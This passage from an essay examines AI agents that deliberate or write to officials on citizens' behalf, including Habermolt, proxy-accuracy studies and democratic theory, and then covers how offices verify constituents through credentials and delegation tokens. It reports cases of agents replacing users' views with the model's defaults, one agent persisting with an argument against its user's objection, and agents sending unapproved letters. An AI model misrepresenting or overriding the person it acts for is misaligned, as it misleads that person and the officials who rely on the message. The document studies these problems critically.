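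Designers usually want an agent to act as a delegate, but its instructions won't cover every situation. The tenant told her assistant that she supports the rent cap and wants to remove the exemption for newer buildings. On the panel's third day, a landlord offers to accept removing the exemption in return for a higher cap. A strict delegate would have to abstain or ask her, while a trustee would weigh the offer on her behalf. An AI representative will probably predict what she would say.

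When the agent predicts the tenant's opinion, it tries to follow her view as a delegate would, but she hasn't formed one yet. The agent also lacks much of what makes a trustee acceptable. Bristol's voters could question Burke about his decisions, and he lost the seat in 1780. The agent fills gaps in the tenant's instructions with habits it acquired in training, and she didn't choose it for its maker's views on housing. It therefore has a good claim to speak for her where she has given instructions, but a much weaker one where it is guessing.

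### The case for a personal proxy

In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent to take part in politics for them, an idea he called augmented democracy. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, explains the reasoning. Parties offer policies in bundles because few people have time to judge each policy. A voter who likes one party's housing policy and another's tax policy has no way to express that. If an agent could judge hundreds of proposals for her, she wouldn't have to choose between bundles.

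Each citizen would control her own agent, rather than electing one AI politician to listen to everybody. Voters have shown little interest in AI politicians. An "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, got 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposed "voting avatars" that would debate as well as vote, to remedy low participation in direct democracy.

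Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a broader case for AI proxies in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy* published by AI Frontiers. They argue that citizens give governments very little information. Elections are decided on a few big issues, and ballot measures allow only a yes or no to fixed wording, so a popular idea can fail over one detail and then wait years for another vote. A proxy with detailed information about a voter could answer far more questions, choose among many versions of a proposal, and consult her in uncertain cases. Equal access to proxies could also help people who seldom vote and those kept in a permanent minority by district boundaries.

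Schneier and Sanders describe proxies that vote as far more speculative than proxies that advise. They also worry that citizens would lose the ability to govern themselves if agents argued for them. Their case for proxies is most convincing for decisions in which the citizen would otherwise have no voice. If a tenant can't attend a panel, for example, her assistant doesn't replace anything she would have said there.

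### How Habermolt works

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. In *HABERMOLT* (2026), Low, Duys and colleagues report that 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations by May. If the tenant signed up, her agent would go through six steps.

1. Interview. The agent chats with her about her values, asking one question at a time.
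2. Memory. It writes whatever it considers worth keeping into a text document. She can edit this document, and the agent uses it in every later discussion.
3. Opinion. On a schedule she sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those on which it thinks it knows her well enough. It then writes two to four sentences from memory. If she sends it to a particular discussion, it interviews her on that topic first.
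4. Candidate statements. The agent reads everyone's opinions and may propose a statement that the whole group could accept.
5. Ranking. Every agent ranks all the statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner.
6. Revision. She can change the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the agent's own statement at any time, and the site recalculates the result at once.

The instructions tell the agent to express its user's opinion, not its own, without hedging, and to admit when the memory gives no clear signal. A discussion has no set end. If someone adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look at it. Once a week, the site emails each user about one of their agent's actions that another AI model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them.

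The agent can influence its user's opinion from its first question. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, gives the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

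### Three statements and five agents

For example, five agents on the panel might rank three statements. "Removal" would end the exemption for newer buildings. "Disclosure" would keep it but make landlords tell tenants when it expires. "Fairness" is only the statement that rent law should treat tenants and landlords fairly.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
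| Two for tenants | Removal | Fairness | Disclosure |
| Two for landlords | Disclosure | Fairness | Removal |
| One for a homeowner | Fairness | Removal | Disclosure |

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. The landlords' and the homeowner's agents prefer the fairness statement to removal, and the tenants' and the homeowner's agents prefer it to disclosure. The fairness statement therefore beats each rival by 3 to 2 and wins, though only one agent ranked it first and it would commit the legislature to nothing.

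Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that among nine agents, removal beats disclosure by 7 to 2, disclosure beats fairness by 6 to 3, and fairness beats removal by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of victories, each as strong as its narrowest win. Removal's chain to fairness, through disclosure, has a strength of 6, while fairness's direct win over removal has a strength of 5, so removal ranks above fairness. Removal also ranks above disclosure and wins overall, because its direct win over disclosure has a strength of 7, while disclosure's chain to removal, through fairness, has a strength of 5.

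### Similar opinions and vague statements

Low and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745. Those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is".

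Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view was replacing the user's. However, only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. But two other results fit the suspicion. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, and agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, had an average similarity of 0.747. Gudiño-Rosero hopes that competition between many suppliers would protect citizens from manipulation, but switching supplier may do little to make an agent sound more like its user.

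The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten discussions, using two AI models as judges. The judges measured how well a statement represented the users by the share of comparisons it won against one that a single model had written from all the opinions. They also rated how easily a government could act on the statement, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Each cell in the table gives the two judges' scores.

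| Method | Comparisons won | Ease of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific. But one judge rated the specific statements as far less representative of users, while the other found only a small difference. Users' own ratings would be the best way to settle this disagreement, but users didn't rate the statements.

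### How accurately an agent can stand in

Accurate representation has no obvious definition when the representative has to speak as well as vote. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider the standard of cloning a person's behaviour, so that the agent would say the same things with the same probabilities in every situation. They find this too strict, because much of what people say, such as their turns of phrase, doesn't affect the result. It can also be too weak, because small differences add up over several rounds.

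Their own definition is based on outcomes. Let *V* be the benefit participants can expect from the group's decision if they all take part in person, and *V*′ the benefit they can expect if agents stand in for some or all of them. The agents are good representatives if *V* and *V*′ are close under every decision procedure the agents might face.

To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records from the Habermas Machine study, in which 2,290 people in Britain discussed political questions in groups of three to five. They kept the opinions people had written but trained models to write their critiques of the draft statement. The mediator then revised the draft using the models' critiques, and another model estimated how far each participant would agree with the result. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all, even when models wrote the critiques for the whole group.

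This was a fairly easy test because each agent already had its person's written opinion on the question. The mediator also tended to ignore critiques that differed from the rest, so a bad agent standing in for one person did little damage. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger model included this warning, but the smaller trained model left it out and wrote that it agreed with the draft. Jarrett and colleagues built the agents to simulate decisions and don't propose using them to replace people.

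Predicting a person's choices is harder on questions they haven't discussed. Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The team trained models on half of the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation. Four of the models were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually did better than a rule that assumed left-wing participants always chose Lula's policies and right-wing participants always chose Bolsonaro's.

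This supports Hidalgo's point that people's views don't fit party bundles. But a proxy that was right 77% of the time would still get 23 of every 100 choices wrong. The models also made more mistakes about conservatives than about liberals, and about people without a college education than about people with one. In some cases, swapping the order of two policies changed a model's answer more than 30% of the time. These models are several generations old and were given only a few traits of each person, so a current agent with a long memory of its user would probably do better.

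The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group thought. The choices of a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in popularity between policies. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%, partly because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. That is a good reason to use such models in opinion research, but it doesn't help the tenant if her proxy is wrong about her and her neighbour's proxy makes the opposite mistake.

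### A trial with 746 people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 746 US adults helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three processes in random order and rated their satisfaction out of 10.

| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
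| An agent interviews the person, then joins the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| One AI model interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

According to Anthis and colleagues, having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, as measured by one questionnaire. Their other results imply about 58% when people compared the three processes directly, and 40% for ratings they gave during each process. People considered having an agent almost as fair as taking part. But taking part meant talking to AI agents, so the trial can't show how having an agent compares with a discussion among people. When the team asked participants to imagine such a discussion, they split evenly between it and having an agent.

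The team also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. The final budget was closer to a tenant's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave exact figures or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on other models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less. Telling agents to argue with logic or with personal stories made no detectable difference. The experiment varied the style of the arguments but not their quality, so good reasons may still have had some influence.

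In another 1,000 simulated discussions, agents wrote a policy without having to divide a budget. They agreed so readily that each discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Such quick agreement would be suspicious in a real panel on rent control, and agents that agree so easily are unlikely to test one another's reasons well.

### If agents did all the deliberating

Suppose engineers have fixed all of these problems. Every adult in the state has an agent that predicts its user's views perfectly and argues as well as any other agent. The agents deliberate about the rent bill overnight. They correct the housing agency's estimate after discovering that it counted 400 buildings twice. They answer every objection politely and specifically, including the landlord's about his boiler. A warehouse worker on the night shift has as much influence as a lobbyist. By morning the agents have agreed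 on a text, the legislature passes it, and everyone is notified.

All three functions appear to be fulfilled, because the decision rests on the relevant facts and reasons, each point received a respectful answer, and everyone counted equally. Transmission also worked, but no citizen has heard another citizen's reasons.

A defender of the three functions can reply that this system only appears to fulfil them. The epistemic function covers people's opinions as well as the decision, and their opinions have not changed since the night before. The ethical function requires respect among citizens, and none of the landlord's neighbours has thought about his boiler. This reply is correct, but an assessor could easily miss the problem. Steiner's coders check whether speakers acknowledge and answer each other's arguments, so they would give the agents' transcript excellent marks.

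Owen and Smith made a similar objection to Robert Goodin's account of human institutions. Goodin had suggested that a party caucus, a parliamentary debate, an election campaign and the bargaining afterwards could each supply some of the virtues of deliberation, making the whole sequence deliberative even if no single stage was. Owen and Smith reply that on this view citizens need never deliberate with one another, as long as the sequence does the same job. Jarrett and colleagues' definition makes this condition exact by treating an agent as equivalent to a person if the outcomes are equally good for the participants.

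Owen and Smith argue that even if the outcomes match, people can no longer regard themselves as equals who reason together and look at a question from one another's position. They describe this as the difference between "we, together" and "we, all". People who reason together may also arrive at reasons that none of them had before. Deliberating also helps citizens learn to form reasons and choose good leaders, which a democracy relies on them to do.

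The point about new reasons is less decisive for AI agents than for Goodin's sequence. Agents might well come up with disclosure as a compromise that no tenant or landlord had considered. But the reasons for it become shared only when tenants and landlords learn of them and accept them, which nobody in the imagined state has done. People already obey many laws whose reasons they have never looked into, but in the imagined system every law would be like that.

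### Deferring to the result

Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) objects to reforms that ask citizens to defer blindly to others, such as experts or people chosen by lot. In remarks quoted in a critical blog post, *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), she explains that citizens defer blindly if they can neither hold decision-makers to account nor help set the agenda. In *The Contours of Participatory Democracy in the 21st Century* (2021), a discussion with Mansbridge and Mark Warren, she warns that people who lose influence in this way stop identifying with the laws they live under.

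A personal agent seems less open to this objection than a panel chosen by lot, because it speaks for one citizen and takes instructions from her. But the tenant still has to rely on her agent's account of her views and accept a collective result from an exchange she didn't follow. With a perfect agent, she would know that her view went into the discussion, but she still wouldn't know why it lost.

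One reply is that all modern societies divide labour. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin argues that people can avoid deferring blindly by judging for themselves when to defer, how far, and to whom. Warren makes the related point, in the discussion with Lafont, that citizens lack the time and attention to take part in everything, so they must trust others to handle much of it.

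This reply works if people have grounds for their trust. A tenant can judge her union by its known interests and its record. She could test her agent, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, by having it guess her answers to new questions and checking its guesses. If it got 15 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could be from about 51% to 91%. If it got 75 out of 100 right, the range would narrow to between 65% and 83%. The narrower range would be a sensible basis for deciding what to let the agent do, but few people would answer 100 questions.

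Lafont accepts some division of labour. She wants panels chosen by lot to alert the public to problems, explain the options and challenge settled majorities, so that everyone else has more control over decisions. Agents could do the same. If they found and published the double-counting of buildings while the bill was still in committee, citizens would have something new to argue about. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) makes a similar suggestion for a legislative chamber chosen by lot. If its bills also had to be considered by an elected chamber, the public could examine them before they became law and would not be deferring blindly.

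### The right to inspect and correct

Habermolt's designers rely on a different safeguard, which is to let users see and change everything their agent has said. Low and colleagues consider this the main difference between their agents and simulations of people, where the people being simulated cannot object to what a model says on their behalf.

Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt had ever revised one, which suggests that most users didn't check what their agents wrote. They may instead have been satisfied, as most participants in the trial by Anthis and colleagues agreed that their agent represented them accurately. But Habermolt's agents had written about 15 opinions each on average. If one opinion in ten misrepresented its user, and the errors were independent, about 79% of users with 15 opinions would have had something to correct.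 For that figure to be only 9%, agents would have had to get fewer than one opinion in a hundred wrong. This estimate is rough because some agents wrote far more opinions than others.

The corrections some users made show what others may have missed. Users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure, and added considerations the agent had left out. One complained of not understanding the opinion at all. Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its new version but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. About half of these exchanges followed an email asking people to review risky cases, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

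The stakes were also low. As Low and Duys observe, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, people don't bother to check their agent if the outcome won't change anything. Users might be more careful if the result affected their rent, but they would also have more to check. Correcting the agent's memory affects only what it does next, so users have to find and fix its earlier opinions one by one, and a busier agent leaves more of them.

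The right to inspect and correct an AI agent is a weak answer to Lafont unless people exercise it, and on the evidence from Habermolt they mostly don't. Voters seldom remove their representative, but their right to do so is still valuable because a politician who fears losing the next election has a reason to behave well. An AI agent doesn't face elections, and the company behind it might fear losing customers, but only if they notice the agent's mistakes.

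Habermolt currently counts an opinion unless the user changes it. It could instead count only the opinions that users have confirmed. It would then have far fewer opinions, but a legislator reading the result would know that a person had at least seen each one. The site could still publish the unconfirmed opinions as predictions of users' views.

### Changing one's mind in absence

Many theorists value deliberation because it can change what people want. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains that Lafont faults small panels because they leave the wider public's views unchanged. An agent that deliberates for a citizen raises the same difficulty, since it can leave that citizen's own views unchanged.

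Suppose the landlord on the panel makes a good offer, which the tenant would have accepted after hearing his reasons. If her assistant can't change position, it will reject the offer, and the panel will have achieved no more than a poll would. If the assistant can change position, she may return to find that it has conceded something on her behalf that she still believes. Even if it perfectly predicted how she would have changed her mind and so got the vote right, she would still hold her old view and might well resent the result.

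On Habermolt, an agent writes its opinion from the user's memory document alone, so the opinion can't take account of other participants' arguments. Agents do read one another's opinions when they propose a common statement. A user who later reads the winning statement might be persuaded by it, but Low and colleagues point out that the site can't distinguish revisions that correct the agent's mistakes from revisions that reflect a change of mind.

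Anthis and colleagues provide the only figures on this. They compared how participants divided the budget before and after each process. The answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when people took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent represented them. It is unclear how much of this movement came from the discussions, because the measure counts any difference between two answers, including those caused by carelessness, and the study had no group that simply answered twice. The represented participants also weren't really absent. An agent had just interviewed them about the topic, and they were rating the process while it went on. One complained that their agent "was steamrolled". The result therefore suggests that people can learn from a discussion their agent conducts while they follow it. The tenant, who has forgotten about the panel, wouldn't get that benefit.

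Her assistant could consult her at the points that matter. When the landlord makes his offer, it could send her his exact words and the best reply from another tenant, and ask for her answer by the weekend. She would spend ten minutes on the panel instead of two weeks, and the landlord would have a chance to persuade her. If she didn't answer, the assistant should abstain on the offer and tell the panel why.

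## Proving that a constituent stands behind a message

When the tenant's assistant abstains on the landlord's offer, the rest of the panel has no evidence that a tenant sent the assistant. Her representative's office has the same problem with letters. Officials and reformers often suggest that public bodies "verify" the people who write to them. Verification can mean establishing any of several facts, and a method that establishes one may provide no evidence of the others.

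### Five facts a check might establish

- A human being is behind the message, whether she sent it herself or used an agent.
- The office hasn't already counted her on this bill.
- She lives in the district.
- She authorised this agent to write for her.
- She approved this text.

Any of these can be false while most of the others are true. A resident who writes from twenty email addresses is a human who lives in the district and approved every word, but the office counts him twenty times. The tenant had authorised her agent through a standing permission, but she had not approved the text it sent in support of a building permit bill she had never heard of. If a campaigner copies her name from a voter list and uses it to sign a message, someone of that name does live in the district, but she did not authorise the message.

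How much an office needs to verify about a sender depends on how it will use the message. To report that 9,000 residents support the rent cap, it needs to know that they exist, live in the district, are counted only once and approved the messages sent in their names. As on the forum, staff can test an argument against the bill without knowing who sent it, but they need to check the source of testimony and expert opinion. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) points out that a false name can make a layperson's opinion look like an expert's, or a company's opposition look like that of individual residents.

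Even all five facts together would not show who paid for a campaign or whether the person thought about the matter before approving the text.

### What each method shows

The table compares six methods, of which personhood credentials and authenticated delegation are fairly new. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and is counted only once. It need not reveal who the holder is. Authenticated delegation is a verifiable record of which person authorised which agent to act, and within what limits.

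| Method | Human | Counted once | Lives in district | Authorised agent | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address form | No | Weakly | Weakly | No | No |
| CAPTCHA | No longer | No | No | No | No |
| Confirmation email | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Government digital identity | Yes | Yes | If it includes a current address | No | If she signs the text |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Yes, per issuer | If paired with proof of residence | No | No |
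| Authenticated delegation | If linked to a verified identity | If linked to a verified identity | If linked to proof of residence | Yes | If she signs the text |

An address form shows that an address is in the district, but not that the sender lives there. Anyone with a voter list can fill in thousands of these forms correctly. The form can catch a second message from the same name and address, but not one that the same sender submits with a neighbour's details.

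An office that uses confirmation emails sends each letter back to the email address on it and counts the letter only if somebody clicks a link. This is the only cheap method in which the office asks the constituent about the text itself. But a forger can supply an address he controls, and the tenant's agent could click the link if it has access to her inbox. The office also can't use email addresses to make sure it counts each person once, because anyone can open several. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about phone numbers.

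Some websites ask users for a photograph of themselves holding a driving licence. Adler and colleagues consider this intrusive and unreliable, since AI can now produce such a picture. Digital identity cards such as Estonia's are much more secure because they contain a cryptographic key that a forger can't copy from a photograph. But they also reveal the holder's identity, which a legislator doesn't need to know to count her as a constituent.

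### A resident, counted once, without a name

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. An issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can trace or connect that person's uses of it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. The credential doesn't show where the person lives, but they could combine it with a second credential that does. One possible system for the rent bill would work in four steps.

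1. Issue. The tenant takes proof of her identity and address to a county office. A clerk confirms that she doesn't already have a credential. Her phone creates a secret number, and the county signs a credential that contains this number and her district, without seeing the number.
2. Tag. Her phone combines the secret with the number of the rent bill to produce a one-time tag. The same secret and bill always produce the same tag, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the secret.
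3. Proof. The phone sends the letter, the tag and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation that convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the sender holds a valid credential for this district and that the tag comes from its secret.
4. Check for repeats. The representative's office looks for the tag among those it has already received on the rent bill. If the tag is new, the office counts the letter. If it isn't, the office knows that the same person has written before, but not who she is.

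In an example with small numbers, the rent bill's number is 3, the tenant's secret is 7, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. Her tag is 2, because 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2.

To prove that she knows the secret, her phone picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of 3⁵, which is 13. The office replies with a random challenge, say 3. The phone multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds its random number, which makes 26. Powers of 3 repeat every eleven steps here, so it can send 4 instead. The office then checks that 3⁴ leaves the same remainder as 13 × 2³. Both leave 12, so the proof succeeds. The answer doesn't reveal the secret because the office never learns the random 5.

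If the next bill's number is 4, her tag for it is 4⁷, which leaves 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find her secret by trying every possibility and see that the tags 2 and 8 came from one person. Real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits, which makes that search impractical. They also need a longer proof of the same kind to show that the county signed a credential containing the same secret and the right district. The phone can calculate the challenge from the letter's text instead of waiting for the office to send one, so the proof works only for that letter.

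### Where credentials can fail

The office has to trust the issuer. If a corrupt clerk created credentials for 500 people who don't exist, the office would receive 500 valid proofs and have no names to check. Auditors could inspect the county's records, or compare the number of credentials with the number of adults in the district, but a small fraud might escape both.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single body can decide who gets a credential. This protects people from a hostile or incompetent issuer, but it makes counting harder. If the office accepts credentials from three issuers, 1,000 organised residents could appear as 3,000 by using one from each. To tally messages on one bill, a legislature would probably have to accept only one issuer per district or require the issuers to check for duplicates together.

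People can also lose their credentials or sell the use of them. A replacement with a new secret would produce a new tag, so its holder could be counted twice. The office could refuse credentials issued after the bill's comment period opened, but that would exclude a tenant who had just lost her phone. Selling is hard to prevent, but the tag limits each rented credential to one letter per bill, so a campaign that wanted 8.5 million false comments would need 8.5 million willing holders. A state legislator with a small district is more exposed, because 200 rented credentials at $20 each would cost only $4,000.

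The credential hides the tenant's identity only if nothing else reveals it. Her internet address or browser settings could link her letters on different bills, and a letter about her sister's eviction might identify her to anyone who knows the family. Extra details also narrow down who she could be, since "a resident of this district" might describe 100,000 people and "a tenant in a building certified in 2012" only 40.

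Even a county that accepts many kinds of evidence will deny some residents a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document. The tenant could also have trouble getting a credential if she has just moved, or if she sublets and her name isn't on the lease.

### Permission for an agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts a system that people already use to let one app read their calendar in another. The design uses three digital tokens. One identifies the tenant, and another identifies her AI assistant and can describe its limitations. The tenant signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the assistant may do and when the permission ends. An office that receives a letter with these tokens can confirm that an AI agent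 sent it, that the agent acts for her and that she hasn't withdrawn her permission.

Limits work best when ordinary software can enforce them, as it can with "Send at most two letters a month, and only to this office". "Write only what I would agree with" is harder to enforce because a language model has to interpret it. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to use alone, and suggest that AI translate them into formal rules, which the user then reviews. But if the tenant's rule had said "letters about housing bills", the letter about building permits would have passed the check, with a valid token attached.

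The tenant would have to sign a particular letter to show that she approved it. Payment systems offer a model. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents, in which the buyer's signed permission includes a hash of the transaction. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The tenant's phone could show her the letter and, when she approves it, sign the letter's hash. If the agent later replaced "remove the exemption" with "shorten the exemption", the office's software would calculate a different hash and reject the letter.

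South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who are asked for permission too often grant it without looking. If the tenant's agent asks her to sign forty letters a month, her signatures don't prove that she read them.

The tokens also name the constituent, unlike a personhood credential. Adler and colleagues suggest combining the two so an agent can show that a real person is responsible for it without identifying that person. If the agent broke the rules, the office could refuse further messages linked to that person's credential.

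### What public bodies do now

Members of the US House of Representatives usually have a web form that asks for a name and street address and checks whether the address is in the district. Advocacy platforms supply the same details when they deliver messages through the House's separate channel for mass mailings. The office can tell from these details only which senders claim to be constituents.

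For federal agencies, the main guidance is the Administrative Conference's Recommendation 2021-1, on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. Danielle Schulkin, an attorney at the conference, wrote an account of it for The Regulatory Review. The recommendation covers tools such as reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the CAPTCHA, and software that groups duplicates. It doesn't settle how much mass comments are worth, because participants in the process disagreed. Some wanted agencies to discourage mass campaigns because a rulemaking is not a public vote, while others thought the comments could show public values or how far people would comply with a rule. Some also saw a use for comments by bots, because bots can find broken links and wrong citations in a proposed rule.

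Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that the recommendation also tells agencies to "welcome" identical comments filed as a single comment with many signatures. This is good advice because it separates the argument from the number of people who support it. But a campaign can copy names onto a signature list as easily as onto letters, so an agency that cares about the number still has to check the names.

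AI has made the 2021 advice look dated, especially on CAPTCHAs. The conference is revisiting the subject in a new project on how agencies receive, publish and analyse comments, including with AI (Yale Journal on Regulation, *ACUS Update*, 2026). Members will vote on the results in December 2027 at the earliest.

Britain and the European Union already run large systems that check supporters of petitions. To sign a petition on the UK Parliament's website, a person states that they are a British citizen or UK resident, gives a name, postcode and email address, and clicks a link in a confirmation email. Officials also look for suspicious patterns. In 2016 they removed about 77,000 of the millions of signatures on a petition for a second referendum on EU membership. Such a light check is reasonable because reaching 100,000 signatures only gets a petition considered for a debate.

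The European Citizens' Initiative requires more proof. If organisers collect a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven member states, the European Commission must consider their proposal and reply. Signatories give either an address and date of birth or an official identity number, depending on their nationality, and they can also sign with a government digital identity. National authorities then have three months to verify the signatures and may do so by checking a random sample. This process establishes most of what a legislator would want to know about a tally, but it also reveals to the authorities who supported each initiative.

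The EU's digital identity wallets could eventually reduce that problem. A 2024 regulation requires each member state to offer a free wallet app by late December 2026. Use of the app must be voluntary, and it must let people share selected facts about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest. A group of leading cryptographers warned in 2024 that the planned design would let organisations recognise the same credential each time someone used it, and recommended a kind of proof that prevents this. Until the wallets include such proofs, a person who uses one to write to several officials will be easier to track than the tenant in the four-step example.

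Some proposals from 2026 would help with parts of the problem. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the government services most exposed to agentic flooding, which would give courts and tax offices much higher priority than a representative's mailbox. In California, the governor signed Assembly Bill 1736 in July. According to the Assembly Elections Committee (2026), the law forbids organisations that employ lobbyists from using a person's name without permission in messages to state officials. The committee's summary doesn't limit the ban to messages written with AI, so the law may fill a gap in SB 1159. But if "state officials" excludes the board of a regional agency, the law would not cover a campaign like the one in Southern California.

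### Testing the methods on the air district campaign

Nobody has established how many of the 20,000 emails to the South Coast air district came from people who had agreed to send them. The table therefore shows what each method would probably have done in two cases: somebody copied the names and addresses of real residents, or residents agreed to send the messages.

| Method | If somebody copied the names | If residents agreed |
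|---|---|---|
| Address form | Accepts the messages | Accepts the messages |
| CAPTCHA | Stops only a crude program | Gets in the way of the platform |
| Confirmation email | Stops messages with residents' real email addresses | Loses residents who don't click |
| Digital identity, or personhood and residence credentials | Stops the messages | Loses residents who have neither |
| Authenticated delegation | Stops the messages | Shows who authorised the platform |
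| Signed text | Stops the messages | Shows who approved the final wording |

Authenticated delegation would have helped most with the main dispute, which is about consent. If each supporter had signed a permission, the district could have checked the signatures itself instead of relying on CiviClick's records. In the net neutrality campaign, contractors had invented their records of consent.

The district's staff asked people whether they had submitted a comment or had authorised someone else to send one for them, according to GovTech. Someone who had clicked "add my name" on a website could truthfully answer yes without having seen the email. A signed text would have answered the narrower question of whether the person had approved that particular email. But a resident could have approved it after a quick look, so even a signed text might not have stopped the message that thanked the agency's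 executive officer for opposing his own staff's rule.

A confirmation email might have removed most of the real supporters along with any forgeries. In the staff's own check, two out of 172 people confirmed, and at that rate 20,000 messages would have produced about 230 confirmations. The rate would surely be higher if the request arrived within minutes of the original message, but it would still depend on how many people read their email.

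The district is considering a secure portal for comments and a "more aggressive" way to check the ones it has, Takemura reports. Officials can also check messages by replying to them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline that appeared to come from constituents, and the people named told them they hadn't sent the messages. CiviClick had also been involved in the pipeline campaign.

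### Anonymity and the right to petition

Americans have long written anonymously about politics, and the Supreme Court protected the practice in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 because leaflets she handed out against a school tax lacked her name and address. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The court ruled in her favour and called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent", a phrase Adler and colleagues quote in their discussion of free expression.

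The ruling protects a tenant who hands out leaflets on her street under a false name, but it doesn't oblige a legislator to count the leaflet as a letter from a constituent. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the court held that the rights to speak and petition do not require officials to listen or respond. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that states may generally disclose the names of people who sign referendum petitions. So an office can probably ask for proof before it adds someone to a tally. Refusing to receive anything without proof would be harder to justify, because it would prevent people from petitioning at all.

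According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Oakland Privacy argued in its opposition to SB 1159 that officials could not accurately separate human comments from AI ones without violating commenters' privacy. This objection is strong against questioning people about how they wrote a comment, but weaker against a credential that shows only that the writer is a resident. A tenant afraid of her landlord could use such a credential and still keep her name out of the public file.

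The tenant would still have to trust the system. Adler and colleagues accept that people may hold back because they fear their words could be traced to them, even when this is impossible. They also warn that a government that issues credentials might force websites to hand over their records. A technical guarantee helps only if the tenant believes it, and most people cannot check a zero-knowledge proof. Independent audits would help, as would letting people write without a credential.

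### Exclusion, and proof without attention

Some of the people whom agents could help most also struggle with identity checks. An agent makes writing easier for a warehouse worker with poor English, but a credential that requires a weekday visit to a county office could cancel that benefit. Checks that look for human behaviour might mistake someone who uses a screen reader or voice control for a bot. The text of SB 1159 on GovBuddy expressly protects assistive technology, and any check on constituents' messages should do the same.

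A county can reduce exclusion by offering evening hours, accepting a letter from an employer or shelter as proof of residence, and letting librarians help people enrol. Adler and colleagues also note that credentials could help some people who have no digital identity. But every office would still need to let people contact it without a credential, such as by phone or in person, and give those messages the same weight.

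Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* objected in 2021 that a draft of the Administrative Conference's recommendation risked treating real mass comments as a disruption. It said that public participation mattered especially to communities of colour, which harmful policy changes affect most. Identity checks could help groups that organise mass campaigns, since officials would find it harder to dismiss 10,000 confirmed supporters as fake, but they would hurt a group whose members mostly lack documents.

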